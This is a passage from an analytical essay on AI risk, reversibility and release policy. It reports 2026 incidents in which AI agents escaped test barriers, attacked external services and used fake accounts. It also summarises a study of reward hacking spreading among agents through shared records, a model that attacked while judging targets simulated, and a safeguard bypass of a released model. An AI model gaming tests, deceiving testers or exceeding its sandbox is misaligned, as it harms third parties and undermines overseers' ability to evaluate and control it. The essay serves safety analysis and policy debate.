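The two barriers also failed for different reasons. OpenAI's had a flaw that nobody knew about, much like the uncounted lithium in Bravo. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access because it judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. A precaution that is adequate for one generation of models may therefore be inadequate for the next.

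The other five models in AISI's test did nothing of the kind in 44 runs, but that is too few runs to rule out the behavior. Even if all 44 had been independent runs of a single model, a model that misbehaved 6.5 percent of the time would have about a 1 in 20 chance of completing them without an incident. To show with 95 percent confidence that a failure happens less often than some rate *r*, testers need about 3/*r* runs without a failure. For a rate of one in a million, they would need about three million clean runs, and customers may send a popular model that many requests in a day. Repeated runs can't help with a failure so bad that testers can't let it happen even once.

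### What many agents do together

Those calculations assume that each run is separate. At AISI they weren't entirely separate, because one agent left public messages and accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this kind of interaction in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. (An agent that worked for several rounds counts once per round.)

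Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One of the tests was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. Agents had instructions not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An agent that followed these instructions could hand in a correct program even though the bad test would fail it, or point out that the test was wrong. Writing code that gave the wrong answer the test required counted as cheating.

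Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated 7 percent of the time. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier work, which labeled each submission accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in that record, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. The model's weights and the rule against cheating were the same throughout.

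Vaid then changed one thing at a time to find out what made the cheating spread. These are some of the results:

- **One sentence was enough to start it.** When the record was empty but the instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated. Without the sentence, 4 of 68 agents in a team with an empty record did.
- **Rejecting a cheat helped only partly.** An AI reviewer approved just 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated as well.
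- **It carried over to a new problem.** Of agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on their next problem, compared with 32 percent of those who had started with an empty record. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes.
- **Timing mattered for warnings.** After a warning from an honest teammate, 20 percent cheated if the record did not label the cheat, but 82 percent did if it was already marked as accepted.

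The largest experiment put agents in 12 networks of 256, where each agent could see the work of six neighbors. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network, and marked no submission as accepted. Over three rounds, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent when the honest agents stayed silent, but stayed at 12 percent when they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for agents without one.

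The important comparison for premise 2 is between 7 percent and 94 percent. A developer who tested GPT-5.6 Luna alone would have correctly concluded that it usually obeys the rule, but that conclusion would have been nearly useless for predicting what a team of the same agents would do once one cheat had got through. Releasing a model puts it in contact with other companies' agents and with shared records its developer has never seen, and nobody can test all those combinations.

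The study also gives evidence that this kind of spread is not inevitable. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Every task was a programming problem with one bad test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the percentages may be quite different in ordinary work. The experiments also show that researchers can measure how groups behave, but they have to test groups to do it, and most evaluations don't.

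### Failures that repeat and failures that fade

Some of the evidence since July is more encouraging. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt AISI's test as a simulation, and the model often attacked, as it had in July. If a failure repeats under similar conditions, researchers can study what causes it and check whether a fix works.

In the replays, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. So a tester can't find out what the model will do by asking it whether an attack would cause harm. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, which suggests that the problem isn't due to one company's training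 mistake. They could design the replays only because they knew from the real incident what to look for.

AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Developers may be learning to prevent these attacks through better training, or the newer models may have been more aware that they were being evaluated, in which case they might behave worse in real use. Both explanations could be partly true, and we can't tell from a lower rate of attacks in the same kind of test how much each contributed.

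The harm in July was also small. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. At Hugging Face, most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions failed, and an employee who helped write the company's report noticed that the agent gave destructive commands to the cloud systems only in a mode that simulates the result.

But no one had ensured in advance that the harm would be small. The agents were trying to get test answers, and breaking things would not have helped. At AISI, a maintainer was suspicious of some code, and a member of the public opened a suspicious file in a secure environment. AISI writes that in several cases the margin of safety was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. The incidents are a useful warning, but the limited harm does not show that such behavior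 is safe.

### Which effects have a bound

Suppose a bank lets an AI model send payments from one account and caps the total leaving that account at $10,000 a day. The bank can then lose at most $310,000 in payments in a month, however clever or dishonest the model is. Running more copies of the model doesn't raise that maximum, because the cap applies to the account. As in the Trinity calculation, the bank assumes the worst possible behavior and still gets a finite number.

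It has the same weaknesses as that calculation. It covers only one kind of harm, and the model might still leak customers' details without moving any money. It also assumes the model cannot change the limit. If the limit is a setting on a computer the model can reach, the limit may fail as OpenAI's isolated environment did. A limit that a different bank enforces on separate computers is harder to get around, and an unplugged cable is even harder to get around.

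Premise 2 is false for some uses of AI, because people can bound many of the direct effects of a system that has few powers and a narrow connection to the world. A program that only predicts the shapes of proteins can't send messages to anyone, even if nobody understands how it works. A trial with a hundred users who can each make ten requests a day will produce at most 1,000 answers a day, which staff could read.

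The claim that the consequences are unpredictable is much more plausible for a general-purpose model on general release. Millions of people will use the model in ways its developer hasn't thought of, give it tools the developer didn't test, and connect it to agents from other companies. The developer can estimate how often common failures will happen and watch for slow effects such as changes in employment, but it can't calculate a maximum for the damage from a rare misuse or from many agents influencing each other. If it publishes the weights, it also can't enforce the limits it planned.

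Developers are more likely to be able to limit the effects of internal use than those of release, because they control the computers and know who is using them. OpenAI had that advantage when the Hugging Face attack began, and had only one narrow link to guard, but didn't know the link was faulty. To set a reliable limit on the effects of internal use, developers would have to assume that every software barrier has a flaw the model can find, and then ask what would still limit the damage.

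As models improve, that assumption becomes harder to satisfy. If a system is far more intelligent than the people guarding it, the equivalent of the Trinity physicists' worst case is that it finds every flaw there is. Its owners could disconnect it from every network, but it would be useless unless somebody read its answers and acted on some of them. Its effects would then depend on what it could persuade those people to do, and nobody knows how to calculate a limit on that.

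## Which steps can be taken back

If nobody can calculate how much harm an AI system might do, it matters a great deal whether people can stop it and repair the damage. Premise 3 of the lever argument is that some effects of more capable AI are irreversible. This is true of only some steps in building and releasing a model.

### What a shutdown leaves behind

Suppose a company discovers that criminals are using its model to break into hospitals, and shuts the model down within an hour. Four things could still prevent a return to the way things were:

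- **Copies.** If other people have the weights, they can keep running the model.
- **Knowledge.** The criminals still know about the weaknesses the model found, and rival developers know that such a model is possible.
- **Dependence.** Honest customers may have arranged their work around the model, so that they can't afford to lose it.
- **Damage.** The criminals still have the patients' records, and anyone who died because a hospital's computers failed is still dead.

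Withdrawing a model gets rid of its copies only if the developer holds all of them. It doesn't erase what people have already learned or undo past damage, and it hurts those who have come to depend on the model. Other measures sometimes help, such as a hospital fixing a weakness that criminals know about, which makes their knowledge of it useless.

The table goes through the steps in order, from publishing research to relying on a finished system. The times are rough.

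| Step | What undoing it would take | Who could do it, and how fast | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a research result | Making everyone forget it | Nobody | The method, and the knowledge that it works |
| Training a model | Deleting the weights and all backups | The developer, in hours | The skill to train it again, and any stolen copy |
| Internal deployment | Shutting the model down, canceling its passwords and checking its work | The developer, in minutes once someone notices a problem, but checking could take months | Software and newer models it helped to build, and any harm outside the company |
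| Access for chosen partners | Closing a few accounts | The developer, in minutes | What the partners learned and made |
| Public access through the developer's servers | Closing all accounts | The developer, or a government with power over it, within a day | What users learned and made, harm already done, and stranded customers |
| Open weights | Deleting every copy in the world | Nobody | The model, including altered versions |
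| Reliance by firms and states | Restoring the old way of working or finding a substitute | Each organization, over months or years | Lost skills and the cost of the change |

Later steps are not always harder to undo than earlier ones. Publishing a research paper comes first and is as final as publishing a model's weights, whereas a developer can cut off millions of users' access to a model in a day.

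### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. The company worried that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive writing in bulk, so it published only a small version, with 124 million parameters (another word for weights). It published larger versions in May and August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the project, explains that this "staged release" left time between versions to study risks and benefits.

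Outside researchers used that time. A team at the Middlebury Institute, for example, showed that further training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. But when OpenAI published the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Withholding GPT-2's weights did not stop others from learning how to build the model. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a version about five times as large as the one OpenAI was still withholding. One independent researcher, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his replication in defiance of OpenAI. According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers, which made a difference only because he had not yet published.

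Many machine-learning researchers accused OpenAI of seeking attention and of making its work harder to check. GPT-2 was also too weak to show whether a staged release can contain a dangerous model. Because OpenAI published the weights, it could not have taken back any of the four versions. Staging divided one large irreversible step into smaller ones and let the company stop between them.

A developer that has kept its model private is in a better position, because it can delete the file. But its engineers will remember how to make another, and deletion doesn't help if a thief already has a copy. Jeremy Howard (2023) points out in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that a model is only a set of numbers, which people can obtain through bribery or blackmail and then copy for free.

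### Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026 Anthropic tried a more reversible kind of staging by limiting who could use a model. *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on April 7, announced that the company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Anthropic decided against a general release and gave access to a group of large companies, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

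Anthropic could have cut off any of these partners quickly. It had less control over what they learned, but a flaw is of little use to an attacker once somebody has repaired it, so the project's success depended on repairs, which were slow. By May 22, according to Anthropic, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws and the maintainers had repaired 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

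Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) finds something "fishy" in these figures and objects that Anthropic refused to release the details. Anthropic says that most of the flaws were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before publication, and that details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. This is a good reason for secrecy, but the secrecy meant that outsiders had to take much of the project's success on trust.

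On June 9, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with added safeguards that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 is modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. Eighteen days before the release, Anthropic had written that no company had safeguards strong enough for such a release. Maintainers who received a flaw report from Anthropic on April 7 would still have had almost four weeks of their 90 days left when Fable 5 came out.

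The defenders' head start may also have been shorter than nine weeks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the skeptics' point that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model already on general release, was about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests.

### Two interventions from Washington

Fable 5 had been available for three days when the US government intervened. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to its Fable and Mythos models. The order arrived on June 12 and applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it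 disabled both models for everyone.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and have it find software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says several weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it blocks more harmless requests too. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

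In the second intervention, in late June, the administration asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed but said this should not become "the long-term default", partly because it kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems, as *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports. OpenAI released the model generally on July 9, after what Altman called "many changes", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

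These cases show that a government can reverse a public release within hours if it has power over the developer and the developer controls the servers. The government could not have recovered anything attackers learned from Fable 5 during its three days on the market, although Anthropic said nobody had shown the company a bypass that led to harm. The public had not yet used GPT-5.6, so there was much less to undo.

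### Waymo leaves the freeway

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had to withdraw part of its service in November 2026. On November 5, three of its cars drove into a closed section of a California freeway, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The state barred Waymo from freeways on November 11. The company then stopped freeway rides in all its markets but kept operating on city streets, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

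Waymo also filed two safety recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished updating the software before it filed the recall. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no repair for that problem yet, so it kept the cars off freeways.

Withdrawal was easy because Waymo operates the cars and can change the software in all of them. Repair was harder, since Waymo had stopped freeway rides in May over construction zones and resumed them later in the year, but its cars drove into closed lanes again. Federal regulators are also investigating whether an earlier software update failed to stop Waymo cars from passing school buses, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*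 (2026). Most of the violations happened after the update. A recall also can't undo a collision, such as one in January when a Waymo car struck a child near a school.

People noticed the freeway problem quickly because it happened in public, and a car can hurt only those near it. If a model helps a thief copy a database, there may be no visible sign of the theft for months.

### When switching off costs too much

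Customers could do without Fable 5 for 19 days partly because they had barely started using it and Anthropic's other models still worked. Passengers who lost Waymo's freeway rides could take slower roads. Withdrawing a system would be much harder if a hospital had spent five years building its records, schedules and staff training around it.

*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* offers a simple model of how organizations get into this position. In it, organizations give work to whichever person or system has the highest value of *q*/*c* + *ηm*, where *q* is the quality of the work, *c* is its cost, *m* is how well the person or system fits with everything around it, and *η* is how much that fit matters. Each task an organization hands to a system raises that system's *m*, because people adapt their other work to it. The paper does not test the model against data, but the model explains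 how a firm might keep a system even after a safer one with a better *q*/*c* appears.

The paper proposes denying AI systems three kinds of authority: the final say over decisions that are hard to reverse, direct control of critical resources such as energy supplies, and the power to expand their own permissions without outside approval. These limits would probably prevent some sudden disasters, but they would do less to prevent gradual dependence. The chief executive in Aguirre's example keeps the final say and still clicks "yes, go ahead" every time. The paper also predicts that competition will erode these limits, because human review takes time and money.

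Dependence on AI is therefore irreversible only in a loose sense. It remains physically possible to stop using AI, and a determined firm or government could rebuild what it had before. But stopping gets harder with every year of use, so a system that was easy to give up in its first month may be nearly impossible to give up in its tenth year.

### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example of an irreversible step. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that this irreversibility makes everything a developer does before publication more important.

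Models with published weights are also getting closer to the best closed models, whose weights stay private. In July 2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models were four to five months behind closed models on hacking tasks, down from six to 10 months in 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the hacking skills of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model published in June, as similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI treats this gap as time for defenders to prepare, according to The Decoder, so a smaller gap leaves them less time.

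Howard makes the best-known argument for openness. He argues that most people are not criminals, so giving everyone a powerful model also gives it to many people who will look for threats and work on defenses. If only a few companies have full access, they might become more powerful than any state, and everyone else would have a strong motive to steal the models. He adds that rules restricting model development might themselves be impossible to undo.

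Events in 2026 give this some support. Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to The Decoder. One government's order cut off every Fable 5 customer overnight, which could not have happened to people running a published model on their own computers. Project Glasswing gave a few dozen organizations, many of them very large, a tool that the public could not have. The public still benefited, because those organizations maintain software that almost everyone uses.

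Howard's point about irreversible rules is weaker than it first appears. Legislators can repeal a licensing law, though they might not manage it if a few companies had become as powerful as he fears. But nobody can recall a published model, even if everyone wants to. Howard would regulate harmful uses of AI and protect sensitive places such as chemical laboratories, but would not regulate the development of models. This approach could work well for banks and hospitals, which regulators can inspect, but less well against anonymous criminals.

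How much openness helps probably depends on the threat. Software maintainers can use a published model to find a flaw, fix it and send the fix to millions of computers. Defenders against a new biological virus have to develop a vaccine, test it and persuade people to take it, while an attacker may need to succeed only once. Publishing a model that is good at hacking may therefore be reasonable after a delay for fixes, even if publishing one equally good at designing pathogens is not.

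### Compared with what people already have

One common test for a release is marginal risk, which *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines as the risk an open release adds beyond that of existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. If anyone can already get the same help from a search engine, withholding a model protects nobody. Anthropic applied this reasoning to Fable 5 when it pointed out that weaker models could find the same flaws.

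The test can fail when many small steps add up, which the report calls a "boiling frog" scenario. Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises the existing risk by no more than 5 percent. Fifteen releases that each raise it by the full 5 percent would multiply the risk by 1.05¹⁵, or about 2.1, even though every release passed.

OpenAI reasoned this way about GPT-2. Its partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate, on a scale up to 10, how credible they found text from three versions of the model.

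| Version | Credibility score |
|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 6.07 |
| 774 million parameters | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 6.91 |

OpenAI said the small increase from 6.72 to 6.91 made it more inclined to publish the largest version. The increase over the 355-million-parameter version was more than four times as large. Nothing terrible followed, but the same reasoning would permit an increase of any size, as long as it came in small steps. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparisons with a developer's previous open-weight release for this reason, calling them a "slippery slope".

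Another weakness is that only a closed model can disappear from the market. In July 2026, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a long simulated attack on a computer network. TechInformed reports that it reached step 17 on average, while the leading US models reached 28.5. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model a month earlier, had reached only step 11. Publishing Kimi K3 would therefore make a large increase in skill permanently available, even though it would add little to what closed models could already do.

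A new model can also add little to what existing models can do when all of them are already highly capable. In August 2025, OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. Other open models did about as well, so the marginal risk looked small. But the best models were also within five points of OpenAI's estimate of human expert performance.

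Finally, testers can compare only the version of a model that exists at release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that later training by other people can weaken a published model's safety protections, as with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. It also says that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing alternatives.

Marginal risk is still worth measuring, because it shows whether withholding a model would accomplish anything. To keep small increases in risk from adding up unnoticed, a regulator could also compare each model to a fixed baseline, such as what people can do without AI, and limit the total increase above it.

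### Rules for release

The harder a step is to undo, the more evidence a developer should have to show before taking it. For a model on its own servers, a developer might reasonably rely on good testing, close monitoring and a working shutdown procedure. It needs much stronger evidence before publishing weights, since it can't recall them if it later finds a problem. The framework for open-weight models calls for the most intensive testing and an outside audit when a release would exceed the best closed models. It also calls for continued monitoring, which can warn defenders about problems found after release.

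California has made clear that Waymo must show its cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return to freeways. The state has set no deadline for its decision. In the Fable 5 case, by contrast, Anthropic says the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, which would make it hard for the company to prove that it had fixed the problem. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wants a legal process that is transparent and based on technical facts.

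The heads of the leading companies disagree about who should judge the proof, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a release immediately. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded body under federal oversight, with voluntary reviews that could later become mandatory. Altman proposes a US-led international forum. Critics fear that large companies would cope with any of these systems much more easily than start-ups and open-source developers would. Howard has a similar worry about concentrated power.

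Staging helps if each stage reveals something relevant to the next and somebody is prepared to stop. It makes sense to put the reversible stages first. Moonshot AI, for example, offered Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two institutes tested the model in those 11 days, but a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to repair on average. A stage should be long enough for defenders to act on what they learn. It should also include new tests whenever the developer gives the model new tools or a wider audience.

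A developer should also decide before release what would make it withdraw a model, who could authorize that, and how customers would manage afterwards. Anthropic had to cut off everyone in June because it couldn't separate the users named in the order from the rest. Shutdown procedures also depend on somebody noticing the problem, which took AISI's staff about three days in July. Customers need their own plans, and a hospital can't know whether it could work for a day without its AI system unless it has tried.

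## Whether not knowing is a reason to wait

Nobody can recall a published model or calculate the most harm a general-purpose model could do once released. Premise 4 of the lever argument is that these two facts together are a reason to hold back. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when results are uncertain, supports this premise in some circumstances but not others, depending mostly on whether people would learn anything useful while they waited.

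### Expected value and option value

The usual way to compare risky choices is by expected value, which is the sum of the values of a choice's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A raffle ticket with a 1 in 10 chance of winning $50 has an expected value of $5. On this method, uncertainty is not a reason against a choice, because an act that might end badly can still be the best one available.

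The calculation changes if it is possible to wait. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this for decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Suppose a government is thinking of flooding a valley to build a dam. If it waits, it can leave the valley alone if it learns that the valley is precious, and still build if it learns that the valley is ordinary. Once it has built the dam, it can't use what it learns to make that choice. The extra value of waiting is called option value, or more precisely quasi-option value. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

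The economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year. According to *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002), both results cover all-or-nothing choices and choices whose benefits rise in proportion to the investment. Pulling a lever is an all-or-nothing choice, so the lever argument fits the original theory well. In that theory, the prospect of learning strengthens the case for waiting, but that case may still be too weak to justify a delay.

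The theory is less settled on pacing, the choice of how much to do and how fast. Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that the earlier results relied on special cases and that the prospect of learning can sometimes justify doing more now. Ulph and Ulph found an example in climate policy in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*. In their model, for most of the values they tried, governments that expected to learn more about the damage from warming should cut emissions less in the meantime, whereas many economists had assumed they should cut more. Narain and colleagues replied that the prospect of learning is a reason to do less now in many more cases than these critics thought, and that the true exceptions are probably unimportant in practice.

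Delay can also do irreversible harm, as it does to people who die waiting for a cure. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy may be impossible to recover, just like the benefits of whatever the policy protects.

### A worked example

Suppose a technology has a 95 percent chance of being good and a 5 percent chance of being bad. Using it gains 100 units if it is good and irreversibly loses 1,000 if it is bad, where the units could be lives or billions of dollars. Waiting one period, perhaps a year, reduces the value of everything that happens afterwards by 5 percent.

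| Case | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 | 45 |
| Wait, learn the truth, and act only if the technology is good | 0.95 × 0.95 × 100 | 90.25 |
| Wait, learn nothing, and act anyway | 0.95 × 45 | 42.75 |
| Act now, if people can reverse a bad result at a loss of 50 | 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 50 | 92.5 |
| Use 10% now, then the rest if it is good | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 0.95 × 90 | About 85.7 |
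| The same trial, if even the trial risks the whole loss | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 0.95 × 90 | About 40.7 |

If waiting reveals the truth, it is worth twice as much as acting now, because it avoids the disaster with only a short delay. Acting now is still better than never acting, which is worth 0, so someone who considered only those two choices would go ahead.

Waiting is worth 42.75 if it reveals nothing, which is 2.25 less than the 45 expected from not waiting. If it reveals the truth, it is worth 47.5 more than if it reveals nothing. Waiting is therefore better when the chance of learning the truth is above 2.25 ÷ 47.5, or about 4.7 percent. (If delay shrinks only the later gains and not the later losses, the figure is 9.5 percent.) So people can have good reason to wait for research that will probably fail.

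Waiting is better in this example because the possible loss is ten times the gain and fairly likely. If the probability that the technology is bad were below about 0.5 percent, acting at once would be better than waiting, even if waiting were certain to reveal whether the technology is bad. Much of the disagreement over a pause is about whether the probability for AI is above or below that threshold.

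With the example's original numbers, people should be willing to wait up to 14 periods for a certain answer. They also have to consider the chance that waiting means never getting the technology at all. If waiting is certain to reveal the truth, it remains the better choice until that chance reaches about 50 percent. If there is only a 20 percent chance of learning the truth, the limit falls to about 14 percent. wolajacy claims that a pause would *probably* be permanent, in which case acting now is better in this example however much people would have learned. That conclusion doesn't follow if Grace is right that people would come back to AI later.

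When people can reverse a bad result for 50, acting now is better than waiting, even though the technology still has a 0.05 probability of being bad and nobody knows any more about it than before. Uncertainty therefore can't be the whole reason for waiting in the original case. A developer that can withdraw a model within minutes, and repair most of any harm it does before then, may do better to release it and monitor it.

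In other cases people can learn only by using the technology, so waiting achieves nothing. A 10 percent trial is then nearly as good as learning the truth without using it. A 1 percent trial would be better, at 89.8, if people learned as much from it. This is the reasoning behind small clinical trials and staged releases.

Starting with a small trial doesn't help if the trial can cause the whole loss. The trial is then worse than acting at once, because people run the entire risk at the start and still have to wait for most of the benefit. For example, a thief who steals a model's weights during a trial with a hundred users can do as much with them as one who steals them after a general release. In such cases, people need a way to learn without using the technology, such as studying weaker models. Irving worries that weaker models may not reveal enough.

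### A speed limit that follows the evidence

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land, as Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain in *Quasi-Option Value*. With AI, people learn both by waiting and by doing. *Technology Speed Limits*, by the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), combines both kinds of learning in one model.

In the model, a company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. The technology is either good or bad for society, and scaling it up increases the benefit or the harm. The company may learn whether the technology is good or bad by scaling up or by letting time pass. Learning can also take both, as when a side effect appears only after many people have used a product for several years.

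The company's interests differ from society's. If society's payoff is *v*, the company's is *g*(*v*), where *g* is a curve that rises more steeply as *v* increases. The company captures an outsized share of the gains, or bears only part of the harm, so it is more willing to gamble than society is. A regulator wants to control the company but doesn't know how far the company's interests diverge from society's or what the company has found out privately.

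Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology if it were in charge, given the evidence so far, and sets the cap at that level. The company can choose any level up to the cap without paying a tax. The cap rises if the evidence is reassuring and stays where it is if the evidence is worrying.

They prove two theorems about this policy. The first is that no other policy gives society a better worst-case result, whatever the company knows or wants. If the company knows no more than the regulator, the regulator can't do better than its own preferred path, and the cap keeps the company from going beyond it. If the company knows more, it may choose to stay below the cap. Because the company is more reckless than the regulator, any reason it has to slow down is also a good reason for society. Suppose the cap allows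 a million users this year, but the company stops at 200,000 because its engineers find a flaw. The regulator then has no reason to push the company to add more users.

The second theorem shows that when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, only the adaptive cap both has the best worst-case guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to switch policies. Other policies can match the guarantee, but under each of them the regulator could at some point do better by switching. A company that expected the switch might change its behavior in advance.

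Altman and Brockman's "evolving limits" have roughly the same form, and the theorems are a good argument for that form. They don't show how high the limit should be, so Irving and Amodei could both accept them. A regulator that thought the technology was probably terrible would set the first limit at zero, and one that thought it was almost certainly safe would set a limit that hardly restrained anyone.

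The proof also relies on assumptions that are hard to satisfy for AI. The regulator must measure the level of the technology, enforce the cap, and assign a probability to the technology being bad. The worst-case guarantee covers the regulator's ignorance about the company, but not a mistake in that probability. The model has only one company, so it doesn't cover rivals who refuse to wait. The proof assumes this company is never more cautious than society, but a real company might hold back a useful product for fear of lawsuits.

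Koh and Sanguanmoo write that the 2023 call for a pause "seems premature" in hindsight, because more powerful AI has not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from continued scaling. The lack of harm is weak evidence. In the worked example, a developer who acts at once gets a good result 95 percent of the time, even though waiting to learn the truth would have been the better decision. They also wrote this about a month before the July incidents at OpenAI and AISI. Their point about learning is stronger. If, as Amodei believes, six months spent studying GPT-4 would have revealed little about the agents of 2026, the pause would have been close to the case where people wait and learn nothing.

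### Fast growth, slow adoption

An earlier model, from *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), implies that people should sometimes adopt a technology more slowly the faster it improves. In the model, every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses (a "disaster"). If it does, each sector already using it has some chance of being unable to switch back, much as schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after finding that they harm learning.

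The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely it is that one is coming. Let *μ* be the initial probability that a disaster is coming, and let *λ* be the rate at which it would arrive. After *t* years without one, the probability falls to *μe*^(−*λt*) ÷ (*μe*^(−*λt*) + 1 − *μ*). In the main example, *μ* is 20 percent and a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive. The probability then falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40. The best policy is to adopt the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do least harm, then in the others as confidence grows.

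In that example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent. The faster-improving technology would do more harm in a disaster, because its harm grows with its capability. A short delay also gives up relatively little when most of the technology's benefits lie far in the future. The conclusion depends on the harm being large. In sectors where the harm would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

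Companies left to themselves adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the harm. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could be terrible for democracy and still be profitable for social media companies. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ between sectors or, failing that, a temporary ban on using AI in the most dangerous ones.

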